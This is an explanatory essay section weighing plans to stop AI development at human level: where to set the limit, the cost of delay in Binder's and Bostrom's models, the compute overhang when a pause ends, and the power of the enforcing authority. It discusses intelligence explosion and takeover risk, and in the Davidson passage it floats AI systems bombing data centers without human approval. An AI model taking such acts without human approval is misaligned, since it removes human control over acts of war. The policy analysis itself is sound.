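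The partial test ban of 1963 is a possible model for a smaller agreement on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. They banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. A first agreement on AI could likewise cover what satellites and sales records already show, such as the size of the largest data centers. It would leave out the research inside them, including any work by an AI on building its successor.

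## Objections to stopping after human-level AI

Even if the United States and China overcame their distrust and could verify compliance with any limit they agreed on, they would still have to decide where to set the limit and whether the benefits of delay outweighed the drawbacks. Critics doubt that the two countries could make either decision well. Critics also worry about what would happen when the delay ended and about the people who would run it.

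### Finding the human level

AI systems' abilities are uneven across tasks, although the term "human-level" suggests a single scale. In 2026, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 found better fixes for known alignment failures than human researchers proposed, but experts rejected both papers that agents on the same model wrote about open-ended research questions. Some narrow tools already outperform people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that programs for finding software flaws have been "superhuman" at it for years.

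The plans differ on whether a system would still count as human-level if it outperformed every mathematician and programmer and could run AI experiments alone for days, but chose research questions badly.

| Plan | Where it draws the line | Where this system stands |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer's | As capable and trustworthy as the experts it replaces | Below: it cannot yet take over research |
| AI 2040 | As good as a top expert at practically every profession | Below: development continues |
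| Aguirre's | Autonomy, generality and expert-level intelligence together | Above: it needs government approval |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Better than humans in most domains, or any one of six abilities such as automating AI research | Probably above: it is illegal |

If governments wait to restrict an AI system until its weakest skill reaches expert level, its strongest skills may already be far beyond any expert's. But restricting it as soon as its strongest skill reaches that level may outlaw useful products.

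According to Velikov's summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider the concept of superintelligence incoherent once one separates what a system can do from how much power it has, since people owe their own power more to tools than to raw intelligence. On this view, a mediocre system that controls a power grid may be more dangerous than a brilliant one that only answers questions, so officials should limit what AI systems can access.

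The plans can set a limit without a general definition of intelligence. A quick move past human level depends on AI that can do AI research, so governments could base the limit on that ability. They would still have to measure it, and METR's wide range for the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that any estimate would be rough. Officials would have to act on the high end of such a range and accept sometimes stopping too early.

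Large numbers of copies are a harder problem. Suppose one copy of a system has a 0.1% chance of finding a serious flaw in a bank's software. If a thousand copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and with 5,000 copies it is over 99%. Copies can also think faster than people. A reader of thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* recalled that in AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, an AI did about ten simulated years of alignment work in two months, which is sixty times as fast as real time.

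This arithmetic works only for tasks where someone can recognise a success, such as a proof or a break-in. It also assumes that the copies don't all fail in the same way. If a model would never produce the right idea, a million copies won't either. A large group of human-level systems would therefore probably become superhuman at mathematics and hacking well before it became superhuman at choosing what to research.

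A plan to stop at human level therefore needs to limit how many copies of an AI run and how fast they run, as well as how capable each one is. Aguirre's cap on running speed is one attempt to do this. AI 2040 includes permits for compute, but its scenario still has 60 million agents at work by 2033.

### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the world needs to restrict superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe a future in which AI changes the world much as other important technologies have. Narayanan writes in his accompanying slides that this will take "decades". Before a new ability affects the economy, companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators.

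Kapoor and Narayanan treat misuse separately, because a criminal does not have to wait for any of this. To counter it, they want governments to invest in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments would help hospitals and power grid operators test their defences with AI, and would improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, whereas limits on who may have AI depend on a single chokepoint, which could disappear if one discovery made training much cheaper.

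"AI as Normal Technology" argues that drastic interventions would "make things much worse" if AI is a normal technology (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The main harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality, and a rule that leaves AI in few hands could make these worse.

If AI progress is slow, the burden a plan imposes depends on what triggers its restrictions. A ceiling at the level of top experts restricts very little if AI takes decades to get there. AI 2040 would still impose a six-month pause, inspections and the loss of trade secrets, but most AI products could keep improving. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and the American bill's 10²⁵ would take effect immediately and hold up new general-purpose models, even ones that were only somewhat better at translation or accounting. People who think progress will probably be slow, but are not sure, have good reason to prefer limits on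 capability to limits on computing power.

The argument that AI is a normal technology is weakest for AI research. A laboratory can put a new model to work on its own research the same day, without finding customers or reorganising an industry. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that growth is average and unemployment is below 5%, but those figures are weak evidence of how fast AI is improving inside the laboratories. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is more relevant, although it covers only one company.

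Faster research might still not produce systems with overwhelming power. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom thezvi quotes, sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like himself who don't. thezvi believes superintelligence is probably coming soon, but says that anyone who disagrees should oppose AI 2040 and say so plainly. oliviahelens takes a position between these in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepting that the labour market may still be recognisable in 2035 but thinking that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

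### What a delay costs

If AI development stopped at human level, people would die while waiting for better medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year. A superintelligence that shared human aims might prevent most of these deaths. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A delay would also leave the world exposed for longer to wars and engineered pandemics that such a system could help prevent.

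Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, shows how to weigh dangers of this second kind against a safer launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching a superintelligence today carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, that research cuts this risk by 10% a year, and that other catastrophes threaten humanity at a rate of 0.5% a year. If people launch after *t* years, the chance that humanity survives both dangers is

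exp(−0.005 *t*) × (1 − 0.3 × 0.9ᵗ).

| Launch after | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|
| 0 years | 70% |
| 5 years | 80% |
| 10 years | 85% |
| 18 years | 87% |
| 30 years | 85% |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research removes more risk than the year adds. If *m* is the yearly rate of other catastrophes and *r* is the rate at which launch risk falls, people should launch when the launch risk has come down to

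*m* / (*m* + *r*).

Here *m* is 0.005 and *r* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so the risk should fall to about 4.5%, which takes 18 years. But the first ten years bring most of the benefit, and launching several years too early or too late barely changes the result.

The best delay is much more sensitive to the three starting numbers. This table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the example | Best delay |
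|---|---|
| None | 18 years |
| Launch risk starts at 10% | 8 years |
| Launch risk starts at 60% | 25 years |
| Research cuts launch risk by 30% a year | 9 years |
| Research cuts launch risk by 3% a year | 25 years |
| Research cuts launch risk by 1% a year | None |
| Other risks are 0.1% a year | 33 years |
| Other risks are 2% a year | 6 years |

In this model, an earlier launch is better if safety research is fast, because it soon solves most of the problem, or if it is very slow, because people gain almost nothing by waiting. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible therefore cannot use the model to defend a long delay unless they expect research to speed up. They could argue for never launching, but a constant background risk eventually makes launching look better than waiting forever, at almost any odds of success.

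Bostrom asks a different question, which is what would be best for people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect to live about 1,400 years. An immediate launch then gives people more years on average than never launching, provided that

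(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97%.

With Bostrom's death rates, and the same 30% risk falling by 10% a year, the best delay is

ln(0.3 × (0.025 + 0.105) / (0.025 − 0.0007)) / 0.105 ≈ 4.5 years.

The answer falls from 18 years to 4.5 mainly because of whose deaths count. An ordinary death is a total loss for the person who dies, but it does not end humanity. Anyone who cares mostly about future generations should therefore use the smaller background risk and wait longer. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view.

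Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for publishing an analysis that leaves future generations for later work. He also thinks Bostrom ignores what people want. Haggstrom expects most people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. In his view, nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Requiring consent is reasonable, but a long delay would need it too, since a very sick person might prefer to take the risk.

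The objection that delay would lead to more deaths is weaker against a pause at human-level AI than against an earlier halt, because human-level systems could continue medical research. If they halved the death rate from the start of the pause, Bostrom's method would give a best delay of about ten years, close to the length of the pause in AI 2040. He agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify waiting much longer, but doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

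Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the system to study. He advises moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. This supports stopping at about the point where AI 2040 does, but in most of his examples the best pause lasts months or a few years.

The model also shows why a delay has to bind the governments that feel most threatened. A government that faces a 2% yearly risk of its own destruction would launch once the risk of catastrophe fell to 16%, while humanity as a whole should wait until 4.5%. Binder points out that publishing a new safety technique could do harm. If it cut the risk from 20% to 12%, it might persuade that government to launch while the risk was still too high for humanity as a whole.

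### The jump when a pause ends

A pause that stops only new training runs lets chips and better training methods accumulate, which makes larger runs possible later. Suppose the number of chips doubles every year and methods become three times as efficient. After five years, the first unrestricted run could use 32 times as many chips, each 243 times as effective, which is equivalent to about 7,800 times as much compute. Without the pause, people would have used the intermediate systems and might have noticed problems in them. If governments limited both chips and methods to growing 1.2 times a year, the increase over five years would be only about sixfold.

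In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson examines this danger in the AI 2040 scenario, where the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks. In 2040, it might take less than a day. A country that broke the agreement could also immediately use all the published methods that regulators had judged too dangerous.

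This objection is stronger if the risk without a pause is low. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one cannot make things much worse. But if the original risk was 10%, and a shortage of chips would have kept progress slow, the pause could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

AI 2040 relies on the United States and China destroying their data centers if the agreement fails. Davidson mainly doubts that a betrayed government would go through with it. To prevent a quick recovery, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and with them most of the physical economy. China would have another reason to hesitate. By 2040 it would have about half as much compute as the United States, but after the destruction the stored chips would leave it with a tenth as much.

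He suggests that AI systems could bomb the data centers after a violation without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but governments would have to trust AI with an act of war years before AI 2040 considers it ready to control nuclear weapons.

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, which starts by banning new AI chips and chip factories while software improves slowly. Governments could add chips later if that went badly, but if they started with many chips, they would struggle to persuade the owners to destroy them. The argument is strong, though he is unsure which approach is safer overall. Better software is more likely than hardware to leak to covert projects, and developers might have to use designs whose reasoning people cannot read.

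If a pause ends as planned, governments can prevent the jump by raising the limit in small steps. The danger comes mainly from a sudden collapse of the agreement.

### The people in charge of the restriction

An authority that can stop AI development has to inspect data centers and decide which models companies may build. Bostrom warns that such controls could move the world towards totalitarianism. An exemption for national security might shift AI work to the military, where there is less democratic oversight and a greater risk that someone uses AI in a coup.

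He also describes how a short pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so waiting suits them. By the time the delay has become too long for them, younger officials with their own reasons to wait may have replaced them.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments to need more and more power as AI spreads, and they want supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. The concern is realistic, since MIRI's treaty would ban some research and track researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan's historical examples are mixed. Terrorist attacks with dynamite helped the FBI expand its surveillance. The American government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions.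 An agency that controlled access to the most capable AI might be harder to challenge.

Scott Alexander argues in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that inspectors can leave personal computers alone. *AI 2040* estimates that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, too many to assemble in secret. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, training the same model would take only 0.2% to 0.4% of them after three years. The case for leaving personal devices alone therefore also depends on slowing research.

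AI 2040's defenders accept part of the objection. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* concedes that more government involvement is a downside for anyone who expects governments to use it badly. It prefers tradable permits where possible because they leave more decisions to the market, but admits that limits on algorithms are harder to design this way. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan agrees that governments might start it and then switch to a more authoritarian version, such as one that gives users less privacy. The defender replies that other plans carry the same risk, and that AI 2040 at least spreads leading AI among more companies and countries.

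An unrestricted race to superintelligence could also concentrate power, since the winner might control a system that no outsider was allowed to inspect. But the race might not produce a single winner, whereas a restriction is certain to give officials new powers. The case for a restriction is therefore much stronger if its rules also bind the governments that enforce it, including their armed forces.

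Legislators could also make the powers expire unless they voted to renew them. That would make it harder for officials to keep control indefinitely. But it would also give companies a date to stockpile chips for, which could make the jump in AI capabilities larger when the restrictions end.
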